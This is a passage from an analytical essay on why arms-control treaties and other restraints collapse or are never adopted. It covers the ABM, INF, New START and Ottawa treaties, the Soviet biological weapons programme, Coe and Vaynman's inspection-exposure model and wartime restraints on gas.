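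Critics of arms control argue that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did little harm. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, points out that the United States and Russia went on to sign the Moscow Treaty, which reduced their offensive forces. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they signed it in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Bush had planned to cut American forces anyway and agreed to a treaty only because Russia insisted. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new long-range weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences, but he had his own reasons to blame Washington, so his claim does not settle whether the withdrawal did harm.

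The **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty** of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the ban. Russia denied it and made accusations in return. The United States left on 2 August 2019, giving the Russian missile as its formal reason. American officials had also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build a large force of such missiles, and this made the treaty less attractive to keep.

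The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing, and many of its members later joined NATO. The parties negotiated an updated version in 1999, which NATO members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally left in November 2023, saying that NATO's enlargement had made the treaty obsolete. NATO members then suspended their participation.

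The CFE treaty, which entered into force in 1992, has at least two possible end dates. A researcher who goes by behaviour would choose 2007, when Russia stopped supplying information and admitting inspectors, and would count 15 years. One who goes by legal status would choose 2023 and count 31 years.

The last of the four, **New START**, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in February 2011, and in 2021 the parties used the only extension it allowed. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, inspections did not resume, although Russia said it would still respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), two arms control specialists, noted in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without a limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades.

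This expiry counts as a collapse because Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that would include China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August. The case is less clear-cut because Russia had already stopped the inspections when it made this offer.

By late 2026 nothing had replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After six months, a source told Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised to talk about nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations.

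China has little reason to join a nuclear arms treaty with the United States and Russia. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two. Freezing these numbers would leave China with about an eighth of either rival's total, a far worse ratio than the one Japan rejected in 1934. Equal ceilings would require the United States and Russia to make enormous cuts or let China build up to their level.

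### Land mines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Scharre and Lamberth rated it generally successful, but noted that as early as 2014 Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving. They also suggested that many countries had joined after the Cold War believing they no longer needed the mines.

Five countries have since left the Ottawa Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an article in an international affairs newsletter, reports that NATO members on the eastern flank are planning to lay mines again.

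Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mines give "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reply that the treaty does not permit suspension. Ukraine also cannot easily withdraw, because a withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a country that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends.

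The drafters meant the withdrawal rule to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The five departures are consistent with that incentive, though those governments might have left under any rule.

The five departing countries had also joined late. The treaty took effect in 1999, but they became full members between 2003 and 2012, Finland and Poland last. Their memberships lasted between 13 and 22 years. They may have joined late because they had doubts from the start, in which case the treaty did not lose its most committed supporters. Norway, an early member that also borders Russia, has stayed in. This single case is weak evidence that a Russian border is not enough to make a government leave.

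The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs do not explode when they land, and they kill civilians later. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025 after 14 years as a member, saying that it needed every available means of defence. It was the first country to leave and is so far the only one. The convention was already under strain from non-members. Russia and Ukraine had both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States had supplied them to Ukraine. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reported new threats of countries buying the weapons.

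### A ban on noise that took the form of a ban on speed

Civilian restraints can end for different reasons. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Aircraft at that speed create shock waves that people on the ground hear as booms. In 1964 the agency had tested public tolerance by sending 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) also traces the ban to surveys that showed public concern about noise.

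The ban lasted half a century with little challenge, partly because few aircraft could have broken it. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to have a long career, flew mostly over the ocean and retired in 2003. The ban's age is therefore weak evidence that it would have survived strong opposition from industry.

In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flights over America. On 30 June 2026 the agency proposed a noise standard to replace it, arguing that new designs have eliminated the boom (Funk, 2026, *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America*). Rowe (2026), in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, describes a NASA test aircraft that produces only a quiet thump. The administration wants a new noise threshold by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For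 Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). As of early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the ban still stands.

The ban restricted speed because, in 1973, speed and noise went together. If engineers have found a way to fly fast without the noise, a noise limit could replace the ban, protecting people on the ground just as well while allowing faster travel. If the new threshold turns out to be too lax, the people under the flight paths will have lost a restraint they wanted to keep.

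### Survival on paper

Some restraints stay in force while a party secretly ignores them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that held its official documents. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in 1973–74, ran research institutes and production plants under cover of making vaccines and other medical products. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

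The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but outside scientists disagreed about the cause for years, and some accepted the Soviet account. Firmer evidence of a Soviet weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

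One of the world's two strongest military powers violated the convention on an industrial scale for 17 years after it took effect. A researcher who compiled a list of successful restraints in 1985 would probably have included the convention, and checking the list again in 1988 would not have exposed the error. The "intact" label in the 2022 follow-up could be wrong in the same way, because the convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected a proposed verification protocol in 2001.

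Syria's chemical weapons pose the opposite problem, since many of the violations became public. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under an arrangement between the United States and Russia, and it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin and chlorine after it joined, including in the attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

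Detection led to little punishment. Russia used its Security Council veto to end an earlier joint investigation in 2017. The United States and its allies carried out air strikes in 2017 and 2018, and the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined. Rebels overthrew the government responsible in December 2024, and none of these measures caused its fall.

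The two cases call for different remedies. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme earlier, but Syria had inspectors and used the weapons anyway.

### What ended them

The reasons governments give for leaving a treaty need careful reading, because the treaty's terms shape them. The ABM, INF, CFE and New START treaties all let a party withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Any government that uses such a clause has to describe a threat, whatever its actual motives.

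| Restraint | Time in force | Who left or ended it | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | United States | Missile threats from countries outside the treaty |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | United States | Russian violation |
| CFE Treaty | 1992–2023 | Russia, then NATO members by suspension | NATO enlargement |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Expired without a replacement | Washington wanted a deal that included China |
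| Ottawa Treaty | 1999 to date | Five members | Threat from Russia |
| Cluster munitions convention | 2010 to date | Lithuania | Threat from Russia |
| US supersonic ban | 1973 to date | US government has proposed repeal | Quieter aircraft |

Most of these cases involve countries outside the agreement. North Korea and Iran were outside the ABM Treaty, China was outside the INF Treaty and New START, and Russia was outside both humanitarian conventions. The parties were content to sign even though these countries were outside, but the countries later seemed more dangerous. China had far fewer missiles in 1987 than in 2019, and Poland feared a Russian invasion less in 2012 than in 2025.

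Violations have a more mixed record. A Russian missile that violated the INF Treaty helped to end it, though the United States left five years after publicly accusing Russia. The ABM Treaty stayed in force for more than a decade after the Soviet Union violated it with the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons survived much worse violations. Violations seem most likely to end a restraint when the injured party already has another reason to leave.

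Dodge concludes more broadly that the United States obeys its treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them whenever they become inconvenient. The Soviet biological programme supports this, as does the INF case if the American accusation was right. The conclusion does not explain the ABM Treaty, which the United States gave up for its own purposes, or the departure of five democracies from the mine ban. These governments gave notice and left openly, so stronger inspections would not have stopped them.

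New technology mattered in two cases. Better aircraft design weakened the reason for the supersonic ban, and the prospect of better interceptors was enough to weaken the case for the ABM Treaty. The United States had briefly operated a missile defense site in North Dakota in the mid-1970s, as the treaty allowed. But when it withdrew from the treaty in 2002, it had not yet deployed the newer interceptors, which destroy a warhead by colliding with it. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a far larger missile shield, which the treaty would have forbidden.

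### Did age give any protection?

If restraints became more durable as they aged, older ones should end less often than newer ones. The 20 restraints in place in January 2000 allow a rough check. Ten of them dated from 1972 or earlier, and the other ten were newer.

| Restraints in place in January 2000 | Number | Ended by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begun by 1972 | 10 | 2 (missile defences; strategic nuclear weapons) |
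| Begun after 1972 | 10 | 2 (INF; CFE) |

The two groups did equally well, so the older restraints had no visible advantage. But the groups are much too small to rule out a real difference, and their entries are not all separate cases, since the Outer Space Treaty accounts for two of the older ten. The result also depends on how the strategic weapons entry is counted. It covers a series of agreements that began in 1972, and counting New START alone would move it to the newer group. There would then be one ending among the older restraints and three among the newer ones, which would look like an advantage for the older restraints.

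The ABM and INF treaties outlasted the Cold War that produced them, but each ended after about 30 years. Both had survived several changes of leader, so a forecaster judging by their past would have thought them secure. Officials had built careers around them and allies had come to rely on them, yet a president could end either with six months' notice. Their age may have given them some protection, but not enough to save them once a government decided that the treaty was holding it back.

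### The bans that most states still keep

A defender of arms control can reply that this history dwells on a few powerful countries. None of the worldwide bans on the 2022 list has ended. Five members left the Ottawa Treaty, but others joined, so the total fell only from 164 in 2022 to 162. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift, and the number of countries with mined land dropped from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Clearance has continued despite the withdrawals. MAG, a charity that removes explosives, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed in 2025. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stocks, some 72,000 tonnes, in 2023.

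These are large achievements, and a list of restraints that ended would leave them out. However, counting members gives a country with no enemies the same weight as one that expects an invasion. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and the members most exposed to Russia are the ones that left. Casualties have also been rising. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

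Even so, a ban can still restrain a country that has left it. Finland destroyed about a million mines while it was a member. Poland destroyed a similar number, mostly between signing the treaty and ratifying it. Both countries have to make or buy new mines before they can lay them on a large scale.

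## What do restraints that were proposed but never adopted show?

Many proposed restraints were never adopted. They are easy to miss because, unlike restraints that were adopted and later collapsed, they left no treaty and no end date. A researcher who leaves them out can study why some restraints outlast others, but not why governments reject so many proposals.

Leaving out proposals that were never adopted can also give a false idea of the restraints that governments accepted. The Soviet Union agreed to inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but these exposed nothing on Soviet territory. Coe and Vaynman show in the online appendix to their article that the Soviet Union accepted no agreement with inspections at home until the late 1980s, although the United States proposed several. Someone who read only the treaties in force in 1980 would find no sign of how hard the Soviet Union had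 resisted inspections on its own territory.

### Counting what never happened

Jane Vaynman has since compiled a longer record of arms control in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). She counts about 225 agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year, so they are only slightly more common than wars between states. The count is broad and includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. But it covers only agreements that states concluded, so it cannot show how many attempts failed.

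Two other datasets include failures. The dataset that accompanies *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (Kreps) covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives the dates when they were signed and took effect, if they got that far. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013) covers 42 successful and unsuccessful negotiations from 1945 to 2010.

Kreps's two dates matter because a proposal can stall before or after signature. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has been stalled after signature since 1996. The share of proposals that count as successful depends on which date a researcher uses, and even more on what the researcher treats as a proposal, since governments and campaigners float many ideas that nobody expects to be adopted.

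### Which proposals count

*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) offers a rule for excluding idle proposals, which is that a negative case, one in which the outcome did not happen, should count only if the outcome was possible. A scholar of revolutions learns little from the absence of a revolution in the United States in 1900. Likewise, a scholar of treaties learns nothing about why they fail from the absence of a treaty between two countries that could not have built the weapon.

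To apply the rule, a researcher lists the suspected causes of the outcome and decides how strongly each must be present before the outcome counts as possible. For a restraint, the causes might include a shared fear of an arms race or an easy way to check compliance. The cutoff is often set high enough that every remaining case clearly has at least one cause. *Appendix F*, from a study of government intervention driven by economic nationalism and geopolitical rivalry, objects that any such cutoff is subjective. In that study, setting the cutoff at each cause's median, and then at its average, excluded almost no cases.

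According to the same appendix, irrelevant cases do limited harm because they tend to hide real relationships and seldom create false ones. The sociologist Charles Ragin warns in *Analytic Induction for Social Research* that they can create false ones. An idea that never had a chance of success usually lacks both the suspected cause and the outcome, so it looks like evidence that the cause matters.

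Either can happen. Suppose governments seriously considered 20 restraints, 10 of them easy to monitor and 10 not, and adopted five of each kind. A researcher then adds to these 20 another 80 idle ideas that no government would have adopted.

| Cases in the study | Easy to monitor, adopted | Hard to monitor, adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 serious proposals | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| With 80 idle ideas, all hard to monitor | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |
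| With 80 idle ideas, all easy to monitor | 5 of 90 (6%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Among the serious proposals, ease of monitoring made no difference to whether a restraint was adopted. If a researcher also counts idle ideas, ease of monitoring can look decisive or harmful, depending on which kind of idle idea the researcher collects.

A narrower definition avoids this problem. A researcher could start with every dangerous technology, then keep only those that two rivals could build, then only those on which a government made a formal offer, and finally only those that reached negotiations. Each step removes idle ideas but also leaves fewer cases. The last steps bring back some selection on the outcome, because governments rarely open talks that they think are hopeless.

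Even a formal offer may not be serious. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and that the United States would gain the moral high ground. If neither side would have accepted a proposal, its rejection is weak evidence about what stops governments that want a deal.

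The cases that do qualify are useful for more than calculating a rate. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, argues that they can show how a possible outcome fails to happen, and whether the supposed cause of success was also present in the failures. One of Mikkelsen's examples is Nina Tannenwald's study of the American taboo against using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald examined the 1945 decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found that moral arguments did not play the part they played in later decisions not to use nuclear weapons. Without the 1945 case for comparison, a reader could not tell whether moral arguments had made any difference to the later decisions.

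### Six proposals that failed

All six of these proposals reached formal talks between governments that had the weapons or could build them.

**The World Disarmament Conference** opened in Geneva in February 1932, with about 60 states seeking limits on armies, navies and air forces. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed militarily weaker, and Britain opposed them. Germany demanded the same rights as the other powers. It left for good in October 1933, after Hitler took power, and the conference faded out the following year without a treaty.

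**The Baruch Plan** was the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hatz (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, however, and no plan could work without Soviet consent.

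Scholars disagree about how close the plan came to being adopted. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the years after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. They blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. But Stalin already had a bomb programme under way, so the plan may not satisfy the possibility principle.

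**The freeze proposed in 1964** would have held American and Soviet missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers. The American version required extensive inspections on both countries' territory, which the Soviet Union rejected. The freeze would also have kept the Soviet Union behind in numbers. American officials privately concluded that inspections of production plants were not in their interest either, because inspectors might learn about warhead design. But they also thought they could not verify a freeze without such inspections.

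The United States and the Soviet Union discussed **a ban on multiple warheads**, which let one missile strike several separate targets, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, without inspections, but still allow testing. The Americans had already tested such warheads and the Soviets had not, so each government's offer favored its own side. The 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

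Both countries then added thousands of warheads. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counted this omission among the worst mistakes of its kind in *Worst Ever Treaty Provisions* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). The failure is especially easy to overlook because SALT I would appear as a success in a list of agreements.

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact ran in Vienna from 1973 to 1989. They dealt with the danger of a surprise conventional attack in Europe. Nelson attributes their failure to a lack of high-level interest, a weak sense of threat, and proposals that would have done little to prevent such an attack.

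At the two-day Reykjavik summit in October 1986, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, exchanged proposals to eliminate whole categories of nuclear weapons. They left without an agreement, which Nelson attributes to the threat that the Soviet Union saw in Reagan's planned missile defences, lingering suspicion, and different ideas of how much a deal should cover.

A restraint classed as "never adopted" may be adopted later. The Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights, calling it a cover for spying, but the proposal became the model for the Open Skies Treaty of 1992. The talks in Vienna led to others that produced the CFE treaty in 1990, and the INF Treaty followed the Reykjavik summit by 14 months. Researchers have to record the date their observations ended, just as they would for restraints still in force.

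### How monitoring can prevent a deal

Disputes over inspections recur in these cases, and Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain why. They reason that arming is expensive, so rivals who could foresee its result could save money by agreeing on that result instead. Fear of cheating does not explain why they fail to agree, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle is the other information an inspection reveals. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

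The model has two states. One may arm, and the other watches it and can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. In each period:

1. The watcher either takes action or offers terms on the issues in dispute.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the terms.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in a new weapon. The attempt may succeed or fail.
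4. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it and the balance of power shifts. If it fails, the watcher may or may not detect it.

A deal means that the first state does not arm and the watcher gives it better terms in return. If the watcher detects cheating, it withdraws them. The first state will comply if the reward it risks losing, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is at least as large as the expected profit from cheating. Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to the future, the condition is

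[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period and *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects a failed one. *S* is the value that the deal saves, which the watcher can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of an attempt.

Suppose the issues in dispute are worth 100. Without a deal, a conflict leaves the watcher with 70 and the other state with 20, and wastes 10. With the new weapon, the other state would get 80. An attempt to build it lowers that state's payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success, so the expected gain from cheating is 10% of the extra 60, minus 1, which is 5. The reward at stake is 10, so the chance of losing it must be at least one half to deter cheating. One attempt in ten succeeds and becomes known anyway, so the watcher must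 detect at least 44% of the others.

If spies and satellites can achieve that, the two sides can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If spies and satellites detect only 20%, the deal needs inspectors and must meet a second condition. The inspected state could always expel the inspectors and arm openly, and in this example it could then expect 25. The deal must therefore give it at least 25, which leaves no more than 75 for the watcher. If the inspectors learn so much that the watcher could get more than 75 by attacking, no division of the 100 will satisfy both sides.

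Whether a deal is possible then depends on how much the watcher's military position improves as detection rises. The table assumes that the inspected state would lose whatever the watcher would gain in a conflict.

| Gain to the watcher from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | No limit | Yes |
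| 1 | 48% | 70% | Yes |
| 2.5 | 54% | 40% | No |

The detection needed increases down the table because an exposed state would do worse in a conflict, so it has more to gain from the weapon.

In the top row, inspectors learn nothing useful apart from whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. They also conclude that a total ban can need closer monitoring than a limit. A few hidden nuclear weapons would matter much more against a rival with none than against one with a hundred.

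Some activities are much harder to inspect safely than others. Plants that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and often civilian. Turning that material into a bomb takes little space and could happen at many military bases, so checking for it would expose far more military information. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

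### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors were supposed to confirm that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American investigators later established that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq kept obstructing inspectors, and many governments concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the obstruction took place at Saddam's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Organisation, which concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials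 discuss whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime.

The usual alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for this and a good deal against it. Fear of a coup also fits better with where Iraq obstructed inspectors, since bluffing Iran did not require keeping them away from Saddam's bodyguards in particular.

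Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had carried no such danger. That is harder to accept, because inspectors returned in November 2002 with much broader powers and entered presidential sites, and the United States still invaded four months later. American leaders may have doubted that the access would last, as the model would predict, but some of them also wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

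### The interwar powers

Armies and aircraft were much harder to monitor from outside than the battleships the powers limited in 1922. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after the First World War, and even the French, who were the most suspicious, admitted the supervision had worked.

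Britain refused the same treatment, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan how weakly the Philippines were defended.

British cabinet papers are strong evidence that the government feared exposure. In the model, a government fears that an enemy will exploit what it learns, but British ministers were at least as worried about losing an ally's confidence. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that inspectors would reveal "the nakedness of the land" and convince France that the promise was worthless.

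Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had chosen to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little support for this in conference transcripts and internal British and American papers. Delegates argued about the distinction, but each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

Germany's demands are a serious alternative to Britain's resistance as an explanation for the failure of the World Disarmament Conference. Hitler intended to rearm beyond any agreed limit, so Germany had no reason to accept inspections. Britain's resistance may explain why there was no agreement before 1933, but the later failure can be explained without it.

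### The Cold War

The CIA recognised the problem as early as 1951, when it wrote that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman test their theory by comparing two pairs of negotiations on similar weapons. One negotiation in each pair failed and the other succeeded.

In the first pair, the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's success to satellites, which let each side count the other's missile launchers without inspectors. SALT I therefore limited launchers, whereas the freeze was meant to limit the missiles themselves.

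American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, but their images showed more in 1972 than in 1964, and governments trusted them more. The Soviet Union had also built up its missile force over those years, so a freeze would no longer have left it far behind. Either change might have been enough to make an agreement possible, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered.

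The second pair is the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. But American officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

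In the second round, American engineers found a less revealing method of inspection. The Soviet Union built the SS-20, which the INF Treaty would ban, in the same plant as the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages. An X-ray scanner at the factory gate could measure the second stage through the missile's container, which distinguished the two types without revealing how the SS-25 worked. Both governments also agreed to continuous monitoring of only one production plant on each side. They signed the treaty in December 1987.

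Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose their disorganisation, and the political members outvoted him. They now thought inspectors would embarrass the army more than endanger the country.

This pair is Coe and Vaynman's best evidence, because the talks covered the same weapons and the inspection terms were among the last points settled. But Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds and wanted to reduce military spending. Leaders who want an agreement have a reason to decide that inspections are harmless, so their assessment may have changed partly because they wanted a deal.

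### Other reasons that proposals fail

Monitoring was an issue in at least four of the six failed proposals, but each also had another obstacle.

| Proposal | Dispute over inspections | Other main obstacles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Disarmament Conference | Yes | German demands and withdrawal | Rearmament |
| Baruch Plan | Partly | American monopoly, Cold War suspicion | The much narrower NPT of 1968 |
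| Freeze of 1964 | Yes | Soviet inferiority in numbers | SALT I |
| Ban on multiple warheads | Yes, officially | American lead in testing | START II, which never took effect |
| Force reduction talks | Not a main cause for Nelson | Little high-level interest | CFE treaty |
| Reykjavik | Not a main cause for Nelson | Missile defence | INF Treaty |

In three of the six proposals, the two sides had **unequal starting positions**. The Baruch Plan, the freeze and the American offer on multiple warheads would each have left the Soviet Union behind. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude, in a study cited by Hatz, that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They add that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were equally vulnerable to each other.

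In Coe and Vaynman's model, inequality alone can't prevent a deal, because the stronger side can compensate the weaker one with better terms on something else. That works if the concessions are available and the weaker side trusts them to last. In 1946, the United States probably had nothing to offer Stalin that he would have valued as much as a bomb. But some unequal deals are still reached, such as the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

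The warhead ban is the clearest case in which the demand for inspections may have been an excuse. Each country could observe much of the other's missile testing from outside, so a ban on tests did not depend entirely on inspectors. A government that wanted to keep its lead could still insist on inspections and let the other side refuse.

Domestic opposition is another common explanation for why proposed restraints fail. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because inspections thorough enough to reassure them would be too dangerous to accept. This fits the American senators who demanded an ironclad test ban, but not opponents such as the Japanese admirals of the 1930s, who objected to the limits themselves.

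Vaynman's later book puts more weight on political change inside the rival state. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal. When the rival gets a new leader or its politics become unstable, the government is less sure, and an agreement with intrusive monitoring becomes worth the risk. States that previously trusted each other respond to the same uncertainty by writing down their informal arrangements and adding light reporting. In both situations, an agreement becomes more likely even if nobody knows whether the new leader will be better or worse than the last.

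The INF Treaty fits this account too. Americans were unsure what Gorbachev intended, while his advisers were studying the political damage to Reagan from a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. The two theories are compatible, since political change may determine when governments reconsider a deal, and the danger of exposure may determine what kind of inspections they can accept. Germany in 1933 fits the newer theory poorly, because the talks ended after a dramatic change of government. But Vaynman claims only that upheaval helps on average, so one failure doesn't refute the theory.

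Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They infer that the danger of exposure could explain a substantial share of all failures to control arms. The 40% figure shows that these cases were important, but it doesn't measure how often this danger stopped a proposal, because a few very expensive rivalries dominate it. The Cold War would account for the same share of spending whether this danger had blocked two of its negotiations or twenty.

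## What do studies that include failures find?

Several researchers have compared restraints that held with restraints that failed. Their samples range from three wartime restraints to nearly 8,000 international agreements. They also define failure differently, so their results can depend as much on how they scored the cases as on what happened in them.

### Gas, submarines and city bombing

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany both sank merchant ships without warning and bombed cities, but they never used poison gas against each other in battle. Germany did murder prisoners with gas in extermination camps. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro tried to explain why only the restraint on gas held, judging each restraint by what the armed forces did. Comparing three restraints between the same two enemies rules out many explanations. For example,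 the character of the Nazi government cannot explain why Germany broke the limits on submarines but not the ban on gas in battle.

The two restraints that failed broke down in stages. Germany soon loosened its submarine orders, and Britain let its submarines attack without warning off Scandinavia in April 1940. Both governments had told President Roosevelt in September 1939 that they would not bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam the following May, and Britain began bombing industrial targets in the Ruhr a day after the Rotterdam raid. In August 1940 German aircraft hit London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and in September Germany began sustained raids on London. By 1942 Britain was deliberately attacking residential districts.

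The restraint on gas held even though both sides had stocks and considered using them. In June 1940 the head of the British Army proposed spraying gas on the beaches if the Germans landed. Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in 1944 to study gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but did not use them even as it lost the war.

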